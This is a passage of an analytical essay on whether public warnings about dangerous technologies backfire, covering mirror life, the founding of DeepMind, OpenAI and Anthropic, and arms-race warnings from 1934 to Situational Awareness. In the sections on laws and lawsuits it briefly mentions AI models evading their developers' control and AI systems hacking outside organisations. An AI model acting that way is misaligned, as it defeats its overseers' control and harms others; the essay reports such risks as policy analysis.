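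Next, in the second half of 2024, they briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations, Britain, Singapore and several funding bodies, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. In December thirty-eight scientists published an article in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Because the report discussed feasibility as well as danger, it helped potential builders more than a short statement would have. But it also gave sceptical experts much more to check, and the 1992 remark had shown how easily they could ignore a short statement.

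### What happened to the research

Many researchers from the 2019 meeting had already turned against the project before the article appeared, so private conversations might have been enough to stop the known American laboratories. But Glass found that chemists and synthetic biologists had not known how much progress the other field had made, and nobody could have privately warned every scientist who might later combine the two fields' work.

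The public warning probably had more influence on funders. Ornes reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies have said they will not finance research leading to a mirror microbe. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that British public funders went less far, adding mirror biology to their guidance on research with potential for misuse. It also reports that researchers or funders have scaled back or abandoned the earlier projects, but does not say how much of this followed publication. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, including several who had once pursued the goal of creating mirror bacteria, agree that nobody should create them.

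UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and participants at a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows it to be safe. By February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland he was disappointed because an agreement not to do research aimed directly at mirror life seemed "a simple ask". In July, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still found no government with a stated policy on the subject.

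It is hard to decide which steps toward a living mirror organism to forbid. The scientists who issued the warning wanted work on mirror molecules for medicine to continue, according to their slides for the National Academies. Adamala would stop before mirror ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins in a cell. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror ribosomes could make useful drugs and are still far from a living organism. Ornes suggests that scientists may be censoring themselves out of fear, so the warning may be holding back some useful medicine.

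That loss would be worth accepting if the danger is as large as the authors believe, but experts disagree about this. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones. An immunologist quoted by the immunologists' association AAI (2025) thought the authors had neglected how the immune system could respond and the many drugs available. Fady's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but the evidence that the bacteria could evade immune defences is less certain. Participants in a 2025 workshop said that significant evidence was missing, according to the National Academies' summary, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Fady has proposed experiments that would supply some of it without bringing anyone closer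 to making a mirror organism.

### Whether the warning recruited anyone

No public evidence shows that anyone began trying to make mirror life because of the warning. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that no group was known to be working on mirror bacteria. In February, the people who issued the warning had told Ireland they did not believe any researcher was pursuing them.

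Two accounts seem to contradict this. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says some laboratories have stated a goal of building a mirror cell, but its summary does not say when they did so, and the holders of the 2019 grants would fit this description. *Слишком опасно* (RIA Novosti, 2026) reports that some groups are now working towards mirror organisms. Its examples are Chinese enzymes that copy mirror DNA and RNA. These enzymes have other uses, and the article itself distinguishes them from mirror life. Neither account connects any work to the warning.

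A mirror-life project might take thirty years, so two years is a short time in which to look for an effect of the warning. The Soviet Union kept Biopreparat's purpose secret for well over a decade, and a government that had started work on mirror life in 2025 would have no reason to announce it. There is good evidence that the warning did not make scientists openly enthusiastic about mirror life, but little evidence about secret military programmes.

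The content of the warning gives some further reassurance. American officials told al-Qaeda that germ weapons were simple to make. The mirror life warning described organisms that would be very hard to make, perhaps impossible to control, and as deadly to the attacker's country as to any other. Most armies would have little use for such a weapon. Kalra and colleagues still expect mirror life to tempt some people who reject the scientific concerns, think they can manage the risks or believe they could use it as a controllable weapon.

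Suppose that without a warning, five laboratories would each have had a 10% chance of making a mirror bacterium, giving about a 41% chance that at least one would succeed. If the warning stops all five but prompts one government to start a secret programme, the warning reduces the overall risk unless that government has more than a 41% chance of success. If only three laboratories stop, the limit falls to about 27%. One determined state with a large budget could therefore cancel out the benefit of deterring several laboratories, so the effect of a warning depends heavily on who reads it.

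The first readers of warnings about mirror life were mostly scientists and funders who had no wish to cause harm, but the audience is now changing. Parker and colleagues want governments to explain mirror life to the public and to businesses, which would expose many more people with other motives to the idea. Kalra and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that proposal, advise the United States to take great care with statements that could create mistrust or start a competition, and to commit clearly to not developing mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. Officials can follow both pieces of advice by describing the danger as a threat to every country and avoiding speculation about a rival's programme.

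### How much restraint biology needs

Esvelt would restrict research much more than most of his colleagues. He thinks scientists should pause work towards mirror life, perhaps indefinitely, because no economic gain could justify a risk to all of humanity. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) he argued against trying to identify which animal viruses could cause a pandemic. If scientists published such a list, he reasoned, anyone able to make a virus would know which ones to choose, while vaccines would take much longer to arrive.

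He consulted experts privately for years, then supported a public warning when they could not refute him. His conduct shows that a scientist who refuses to do a hazardous experiment can still explain why nobody else should do it, provided the explanation does not supply the missing information needed to carry it out.

Lewis and colleagues take a more moderate position, treating uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution because underestimating one is usually worse than overestimating it. They would require a stronger reason for disclosure when the worst case threatens civilisation than when it is a new terrorist weapon. They also suggest that authors avoid pointing out ways to misuse a result, even when an expert could infer them.

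Opponents of secrecy can point to a 2001 paper that may have helped defenders. The paper, by Australian researchers, reported that a modified mouse virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised fears that somebody could make a smallpox virus that escaped the vaccine. Some scientists thought the researchers should never have published it. Others credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs, because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough. Both groups could be right, and nobody has measured whether the drugs reduced the danger by more than the paper increased it.

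Secrecy also makes oversight harder. A government that hides its research on mirror weapons, even for defence, may convince a rival that it is building one. Kalra and colleagues call secrecy about mirror life "infeasible and destabilizing" because the materials and skills are spread around the world. The argument against secrecy is strongest for disclosing that research exists, its purpose and its safety rules, and much weaker for publishing the few details that would help somebody make a weapon, which inspectors can examine privately.

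### Choosing what to release

An author with a dangerous result should first ask whether a known group of defenders can use the details. If so, the author can give them early or restricted access to those details and publish only the conclusion, as with the DNA screening tools. If the defenders are scattered across many countries, as flu surveillance laboratories are, restriction may keep out the people the author wants to help. Funders can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding whether an experiment is worth doing before it begins.

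An author who has only a warning to publish has more freedom. Private criticism should come first, because it can correct errors and may persuade the people most likely to do the work. Going public makes sense when there are too many potential builders to contact, or when many would proceed without realising the danger. A public warning should state how difficult and uncontrollable the technology is as plainly as how deadly it could be. It should leave out any details of how to build the technology that experts do not need for checking the claim.

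The clearest sign that a public warning has backfired would be a proposal or military budget that cites the danger as a reason to build the capability. New work by people with no earlier interest in the field would be weaker evidence. For mirror life, funders could watch for both by recording the reasons applicants give for working on the precursor technologies and comparing them with those given before December 2024. A restriction has gone wrong if qualified defenders wait months for access, or if it delays an independent test that contradicts the original result.

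## Warning that AI could be catastrophic

Several people who took warnings about catastrophic AI seriously went on to found companies that build the kind of AI those warnings described. Critics conclude that the people who gave the warnings helped to create Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By contrast, nobody has found a scientist who began building mirror life because of the warning against it.

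The warnings were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded MIRI in 2000, has argued for most of the years since that a superintelligent machine would probably pursue goals its makers never intended and could kill everyone. Bostrom brought similar arguments to a much larger audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

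### DeepMind's first investor

In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the researchers Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel at Thiel's house in San Francisco, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in 2021. Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, was already donating to Yudkowsky's institute. That autumn his firm invested in DeepMind, the company Legg and Hassabis were starting. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

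This was a personal favour, so Yudkowsky's writing mattered only indirectly, because it had won him Thiel's support. Legg and Hassabis already wanted to build AGI, and the meeting affected how they funded it. They might have found another backer, though few investors took AGI seriously at the time.

It is harder to establish whether Yudkowsky also shaped Legg's ideas. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg says he worried about AGI safety well before DeepMind, but he credits Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with his belief that AGI was coming. He read the book around 2001, and it persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. Kurzweil was an enthusiast, and his forecast gave Legg a reason to start a company whether or not Legg had read any warnings.

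### How OpenAI began

On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). In early 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book on his blog. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and asked governments to regulate it. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI.

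*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails, made public through a lawsuit, which show what Altman did next. On 25 May 2015 he told Musk he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed a lab to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He also had a letter on regulation, and advised releasing it only after the lab was under way.

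OpenAI launched that December. The evidence that warnings influenced its founders is much stronger than the evidence that the Geneva Protocol influenced Ishii, because the emails were private and Altman made his proposal only about three months after his blog posts.

But the plan matched the warnings only in part. Altman and Musk accepted that AI could be catastrophic, but added their own beliefs that nobody could stop it and that Google was the wrong company to own it. Bostrom had cautioned in his book that competing projects would skimp on safety. Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised OpenAI's plan to share its technology widely. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he complained that people were arguing over who would use a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave or something", when having any control over it would be an achievement.

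After somebody sent Musk the essay, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, responded to its criticism by saying that the lab should share less as it got closer to building AI, and that openness helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup". Nobody in the exchange reconsidered building the technology.

Musk has since given a simpler explanation. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk dated the insult to 2015, but his biographer, Walter Isaacson, puts the quarrel in 2013, which would mean Musk was alarmed before Bostrom's book came out.

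Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable purpose, so it helped his case to describe its origins as noble. The jury found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict did not settle whose history was right. His old emails are more reliable, and they do show that he feared Google. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". If warnings helped DeepMind get started, they also helped create the rival that frightened OpenAI's founders.

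### Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us" interested in AGI, helping DeepMind to find funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023).

Altman made the decision to start OpenAI, so he should know what influenced it. But he was replying to a public critic who fears AGI, and the claim that Yudkowsky had brought it closer works well as a retort. Metz's reporting supports the claim about DeepMind, but there is less evidence for the one about OpenAI. Altman was in touch with the head of Yudkowsky's institute before he proposed the lab, but comments on a draft are weak evidence that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision. In OpenAI's anniversary essay *Ten years* (2025), Altman credits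 deep learning, massive computing power and a talented team, and does not mention Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky did not want the credit. He has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

### Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. He told Fortune in 2023 that the group had shared two beliefs: that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that the models also needed work on safety. They had learned the first from OpenAI's results. Fear of AI better explains why they wanted a separate company than why they expected it to succeed.

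Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became concerned about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million. He had also invested in DeepMind. The motives of Anthropic's founders are harder to establish. No private emails as revealing as OpenAI's have come out, so the evidence comes mostly from the founders themselves, who have good reason to present their departure from OpenAI as a matter of principle.

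### What would have happened anyway

Facebook, now Meta, offers a rough comparison because its chief executive rejected the warnings. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" and thought disease and violence were much more likely to cause disaster, but his company was still building a large AI laboratory. Commercial demand was already strong. That February Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, sent Musk a list of what rivals were paying. Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, Google was paying another researcher $765,000 in cash and stock, and Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash.

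The main technical advances also came from elsewhere. In 2012 a team in Toronto won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought the team's company the following year. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design OpenAI built its chatbots on. Legg told Patel that DeepMind may have sped things up a bit, but much of the progress would have come "before too long anyway". He has an interest in saying so, though he also admitted he found the question very hard.

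Warnings probably had more influence on the goal. Legg recalls that AGI was a fringe term until fairly recently, and the new labs gave researchers a respectable place to pursue it. They also made it cheaper to pursue. OpenAI's standard offer in early 2016 was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, less than half of what the researcher at Google was earning. In a draft of the launch announcement, OpenAI admitted that the pay was low and said it hoped the goal would matter more. The goal did not fully make up for the low pay, and Musk told Brockman to raise the offers.

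OpenAI probably affected timing most in November 2022, when it released ChatGPT. Google had a comparable chatbot but had not released it widely, and ChatGPT's success made its rivals hurry. Suppose OpenAI brought such products forward by two years, and there was a 50% chance that DeepMind needed Yudkowsky's introduction to reach Thiel, a 40% chance that no other investor would have stepped in, and a 70% chance that OpenAI would not have started without DeepMind to fear. Multiplying these chances gives a 14% chance that OpenAI depended on the introduction, which then accounts for about three months of the two years on average. The warnings led to Altman's email more directly. If there was a 50% chance that he would not have proposed the lab without them, they account for a year on average.

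The safety commitments are the part least likely to have appeared without the warnings. Legg says DeepMind always had an AGI safety group, although its first recruit, in about 2013, would only work part-time for fear of harming his career. According to TIME, Legg also made a point of discussing the dangers with job applicants. OpenAI's founders planned to require board approval for the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

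By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised that a charity could not raise enough money and were discussing a for-profit company. That year OpenAI published work on training AI from human preferences, which Altman's anniversary essay describes as a step towards giving AI human values. This method, meant for safety, later helped make ChatGPT a better product by making it pleasant to use.

| Effect of the warnings | Main evidence | Probable size |
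|---|---|---|
| Who built advanced AI | Emails of 2015, money from Thiel and Tallinn | Large |
| When it arrived | ChatGPT's release before Google's chatbot | Months to a year or two |
| Safety commitments | DeepMind's early safety group, OpenAI's founding plans | Large at first, weaker under commercial pressure |

### Whether a safer builder made the world safer

The case against the warnings is that they gave people who already had money and skill a motive to build advanced AI. Each new lab then gave others a reason to start another, since OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. The labs attracted researchers who might otherwise have worked on advertising or stayed in universities, and they pressured each other to go faster.

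The defence of these warnings is that Google and Facebook would have built powerful AI anyway, perhaps a few years later, under leaders who thought the danger far-fetched and with few people working on safety. On this view, the warnings had little effect on whether anyone built AGI, but they made the builders much more likely to worry about it.

Which side is right depends on whether AI was unstoppable, as Altman believed. Suppose that without a new lab there is a 60% chance that somebody builds a dangerous system, and a 30% chance of disaster if they do. The overall risk is 18%. Then a more careful lab enters, whose system would carry only a 20% risk. If it builds the system first half the time, the average risk per system falls to 25%. But if competition also raises the chance that somebody builds the system to 90%, the overall risk rises from 18% to 22.5%. If somebody were certain to build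 the system anyway, the same lab would cut the risk from 30% to 25%. With these figures, entering helps only if the chance of somebody building the system without the lab was already above 75%.

Altman gave his answer in one line of an email and did not explain how he reached it. This calculation also leaves out that researchers can use a delay to make the first system safer.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

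Vinsel's "criti-hype" describes critics who repeat an industry's boasts, and later writers have made a similar complaint about the companies themselves. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, treats predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two versions of the same hype. On this view, a company that calls a model too dangerous to release is also advertising it, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. Critics can cite Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime.

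To show that warnings are a sales technique, we would need evidence that companies choose them for their effect on customers or investors, or that leaders privately think the danger is small. OpenAI's early emails bear on both. Musk wrote of the launch announcement, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," so the founders used their mission to recruit. But the drafts they exchanged focused on benefiting humanity and hardly mentioned danger. Musk also sounded as frightened in private as in public, so the fear seems to have been sincere, though it was also useful. These emails are a decade old, however, and companies with billions of dollars in revenue may behave differently from a charity with no product.

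Dates could help too. A company's warnings would be suspicious if they reliably clustered before its funding rounds, but a single pair of dates, such as those of Amodei's essay and Anthropic's investment, isn't suspicious in the same way.

Many people who warn about AI don't sell it. Bostrom was an academic, MIRI is a charity, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak freely. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers that year, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. These examples are good evidence against the accusation of bad faith, though charities also raise money by warning of dangers and authors sell books about them. They don't rebut Vinsel's original point, because an honest critic who overstates what a product can do still gives the seller free publicity.

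### Laws, public opinion and a lawsuit

Warnings have also brought AI companies more government scrutiny and regulation. In May 2023 Hinton, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, Britain held an international summit on AI safety and set up a government institute to test models. ChatGPT had also alarmed politicians, so the timing is only weak evidence that warnings prompted these steps. A 2025 California law is better evidence. It requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Lawmakers worried only about fraud or bias would have had no reason to include that risk.

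The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. People also worry about jobs, cheating and fake images, so only part of this rise can be due to warnings of catastrophe.

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, citing the industry's own warnings. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they asked a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) describes the complaint, which relies on California's law against unfair competition and alleges a public nuisance. The complaint lists practices it considers unlawful, including developing AGI or superintelligence and deploying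 systems that can escape their developers' control. It also quotes Altman's remark about the end of the world and Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

The quotations make it hard for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. They do not prove that any particular model is unsafe, and the plaintiffs also rely on recent cases in which AI systems hacked outside organisations. Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), whose full title mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction. The plaintiffs might well have sued without the executives' warnings, though the suit would have had a weaker opening.

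Bot Mutiny covered the case a day after it was filed, before any court had ruled on it. An earlier case had already had some effect. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had then paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A pause is expensive, so a company that warned about AI only to impress customers would be unlikely to want one.

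Lawsuits may also discourage executives from speaking openly about AI's dangers. If every frank estimate of danger is cited in a complaint, company lawyers will advise against giving one, and the public will lose a source of information that critics cannot easily replace. Slowing down also carries legal risk, because a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down.

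### Power, loss of control or a remedy

Warnings about advanced AI can stress how powerful it will be, how likely people are to lose control of it, or what readers should do. Stressing power is the riskiest choice with investors and governments, because it raises the value they put on success. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), addressed largely to the American government, took this approach. A capable reader can respond to a warning by competing, as Musk's emails show. He feared what would happen if DeepMind were to "win", and concluded that OpenAI had to recruit the best people in the world.

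Stressing loss of control should make AGI less attractive to build, since a machine nobody can control is of little use to its owner. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk from AI raised concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about harms such as bias and misinformation. But Altman had written about loss of control himself, and within months he proposed a lab. A reader who believes that somebody will build the machine regardless can treat the danger as a reason to build it first. The author therefore needs to address that belief by explaining what could delay or prevent AGI and how confident anyone can be that it is inevitable.

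Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 articles on frightening messages, many of them about health, and found that such messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. Nobody has shown that this holds for people who run AI companies. Altman's blog posts named regulation as a remedy, but that required governments to act, while he could start a lab himself. The mirror life warning gave funders something they could do alone, which was to refuse a grant. An author writing for AI investors or researchers could likewise ask for something within their power, such as requiring an outside safety review as a condition of funding.

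The clearest sign that a warning has backfired is a founder citing it to attract investors or recruits. Authors can look for this by asking the staff and backers of each new lab what persuaded them to join or invest. If many name the warning, its author should immediately say in public that it was not advice to build the technology.

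## Warning a government about a rival's lead

Musk wanted his own laboratory because he feared DeepMind would win. Governments have much the same fear about their rivals, but they have far more to spend and keep most of what they know secret. An analyst who tells a government that a rival may soon have a decisive weapon gives it a reason to build that weapon first.

Such a warning can make itself true. Suppose country A hears that country B may be developing a new weapon. B isn't, but A opens some laboratories as a precaution, and B's spies find them. B had thought there was a one-in-five chance that A was planning an attack. If a country planning an attack is twice as likely to open such laboratories as one that isn't, B should now put the chance at one in three. B starts its own weapons programme, and when A's spies find it, the original warning seems to have been right all along.

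Countries also arm for reasons that have little to do with a rival. Generals want new weapons, companies want contracts and politicians want votes. War on the Rocks discusses three Cold War studies prompted by concern that a simple action-reaction model had misled American planners. So when a programme follows a warning, officials may already have wanted it.

### Wickham Steed and the London Underground

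In the summer of 1934 the journalist Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of *The Times*, published an article about secret German plans for air warfare. Steed (1934) said he had documents from inside the German military. His main accusation, as summarised in Airminded's *The Wickham Steed affair in popular culture*, was that German agents had released harmless bacteria in London Underground and Paris Metro stations, supposedly to learn whether a germ attack on a city would reach people sheltering below.

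The German government called the article "a crime against Europe and humanity", according to *WAR HORRORS*, a newspaper report from that July, but a guilty government would also have denied it. Hansard (1934) records a member of Parliament asking what Britain would do about Steed's evidence. Stanley Baldwin, answering for the government, noted the German denial, said that officials were already monitoring the Underground's vulnerability constantly, and refused to say more. General Sir Ian Hamilton argued in a letter reprinted in *MODERN WARFARE* that every European general staff prepared for the worst, and that if war came, it would be the fault of people who persuaded nations that their neighbours had evil intentions.

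Steed apparently destroyed the documents in 1939, so nobody can check them now. The epidemiologist Martin Hugh-Jones studied what is known of them and concluded that the experiments had no proper controls and were scientifically worthless. He suspected over-enthusiastic students from a Berlin course on germ warfare. In a letter to the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson, Hugh-Jones (1991) doubted that the documents were forged but left the possibility open. Even if they were genuine, they did not describe a serious weapons programme. Germany did little work on germ weapons until 1940, when its army captured French laboratories that had been studying them. The laboratories frightened the Germans much as Steed's documents had frightened the British, but Hitler later forbade offensive research.

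Airminded credits the article with making the British government take germ warfare more seriously and, eventually, stockpile vaccines. The publisher's description of Balmer's *Britain and Biological Warfare*, the standard history, also begins with fear of sabotage on the Underground. But a government committee on germ warfare did not meet until 1936, and scientists at Porton Down began work on weapons only in 1940, when Britain was already at war with Germany and had reason to fear it without a magazine article. Steed's article probably hastened the precautions, but it does little to explain the anthrax bomb that Britain later tested.

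Similar fears spread among Germany's enemies. *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)* reports that Frederick Banting, the co-discoverer of insulin, warned the head of Canada's research council in 1937 that Germany was ready to start biological warfare. Nobody ever substantiated this claim. Banting went on to plan a Canadian programme and in November 1939 gave his proposals to Lord Hankey, who coordinated the British work. An official who heard the same fear from London and Ottawa could easily have counted it as two pieces of evidence. In 1944 an internal history of the American germ warfare effort still described the documents Steed had used as possibly genuine.

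### The Einstein letter

On 2 August 1939, in the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (Einstein, 1939), which Szilárd had helped to write, Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that uranium might become an important source of energy and might also lead to extremely powerful bombs. His evidence of a German effort was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments.

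The economist Alexander Sachs took the letter to the White House that October. According to the Nuclear Museum, which considers the letter vital, Roosevelt told him, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up." Roosevelt set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium, whose first grant for experiments was $6,000.

According to MIRI's summary of Grace's study, this committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of American work. Wellerstein told Grace that by 1941 the Americans had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that a bomb would be too difficult to build during the war. The British report changed their minds. Wellerstein also doubts that Roosevelt needed the letter even to start the committee, since Sachs already knew about fission and used the letter as a final excuse to get the president's attention, and the Navy was looking into fission on its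 own.

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), which studies the bomb and the missile gap as two mistaken races, takes a different view. Belfield thinks the United States would not have made such an effort without the scientists' advocacy, which may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade. This is compatible with Wellerstein's claim because the advocacy included much more than Einstein's letter. The British work began with a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees from Nazism, who argued that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. Fear of a race was therefore important to the Manhattan Project, but Einstein's letter played only a minor part in spreading it.

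The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, since German scientists had alerted their own War Office to the possibility that spring. It was out of date by June 1942, when Germany's leaders decided against a crash programme. They had heard that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans, who were just starting to build in earnest, did not know about that decision. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after hearing late in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. Belfield writes that no other scientist did so, and that the authorities threatened to deport Rotblat to keep him quiet about his reasons.

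### The missile gap

Mistaken beliefs about Soviet missiles didn't last as long, but affected a larger arsenal. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. In November a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the secret Gaither Report, which warned that the Soviet Union could soon threaten American bombers with a surprise attack. It urged raising the number of planned long-range missiles from 80 to 600. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, possibly as early as 1959.

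Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that in 1961 the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. An American estimate from that September, since declassified, put the Soviet total at 10 to 25 launchers. Both figures were far below what RAND had feared. Nikita Khrushchev had helped create the illusion of a Soviet lead by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

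Belfield estimates that belief in the missile gap brought forward the American stockpile by around five years. That estimate seems too high for the technology itself, because Eisenhower had given the Atlas missile top priority in 1955, two years before the Gaither Report. The belief more plausibly affected how many missiles the United States bought. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, though it is unclear whether he fully believed in it. His administration kept building missiles after the new estimates showed that the United States was far ahead, so the gap may partly have been a justification for missiles that officials wanted anyway.

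The correction had effects too. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States knew it was stronger than the Soviet Union. Belfield describes the speech as a humiliation for Khrushchev and counts the largest nuclear test in history, nine days later, as part of his response, although Khrushchev had announced the test four days before the speech. A better argument is that the speech made Kennedy look willing to exploit his advantage, and so may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

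*Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) uses both cases to warn against what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up "poorly matched" to a state's security. When a reader challenged the longer study, Belfield, who co-wrote the article, admitted that two chosen cases cannot show how often states make this mistake. States also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a rival, as Groves did when he predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb.

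### Did Obama's reports shape China's AI plan?

The Obama administration published two reports on AI in October 2016, one on policy and one on research, and a third on jobs in December. In July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Under the plan, China was to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth a trillion yuan. Chinese planners had enough time to read the American reports and borrow from them, since the first two came out nine months before the plan.

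Both governments wanted long-term basic research, shared data, technical standards, trained workers and attention to safety and ethics. Almost any national research plan would include these, so the overlap is weak evidence that one influenced the other. The American documents have no counterpart to the most distinctive parts of the Chinese plan, which are its targets for industrial output and its instructions for sharing technology between civilian and military bodies. China's plan says that major developed countries treat AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security and are hurrying to issue plans. That description could include the American reports, but it isn't specific to them.

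In their research plan, the Americans had also compared countries by the number of scientific papers they published on deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, and noted that the United States no longer published the most. A Chinese reader could have taken this as encouragement to keep going.

But China had begun earlier. Its ministries issued a three-year action plan for AI in May 2016, five months before the first American report, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering was already working on a strategy for what it called "AI 2.0". Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* in July 2017 that the country's politicians were deeply impressed when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 at Go, a game that Chinese people have played for well over two thousand years. Elsa Kania, an American scholar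 of China's armed forces, found that Chinese strategists were also closely following the Pentagon's plans for military AI.

The Obama reports may therefore have helped Chinese officials argue for a national plan and decide what to put in it, but they probably did not cause the decision to have one. A demonstration and an existing military programme were better reasons to act than two policy papers that mostly discussed research grants and regulation.

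There is clearer evidence that the Chinese plan influenced Americans. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience in Washington that China would catch up by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate AI industries by 2030. His forecast used roughly the dates that the plan had set as targets. For years afterwards, Americans who wanted more money for AI cited the plan as proof of a race.

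### *Situational Awareness* and the fund behind it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of about 165 pages, in June 2024. The essay's argument has five steps.

1. AI has improved at a steady rate with more computing power and better methods. If it continues, AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible".
2. AGI could then do AI research itself, compressing a decade of progress into about a year and producing superintelligence.
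3. Superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage.
4. China could still compete, by stealing the methods from poorly guarded American companies and by building power stations faster.
5. The American government will therefore have to take charge of the work, as it did with the atomic bomb. It needs a comfortable lead so that it can slow down for safety at the critical moment.

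The fourth step is a forecast that China's government would begin an all-out effort to build AGI once its leaders understood what was at stake. Aschenbrenner did not show that this effort had already begun. His essay explained the stakes at length, and it was free, so Chinese leaders could read it too. The fifth step depends on a lead large enough to give up. If the essay persuaded both governments, each would be less willing to slow down.

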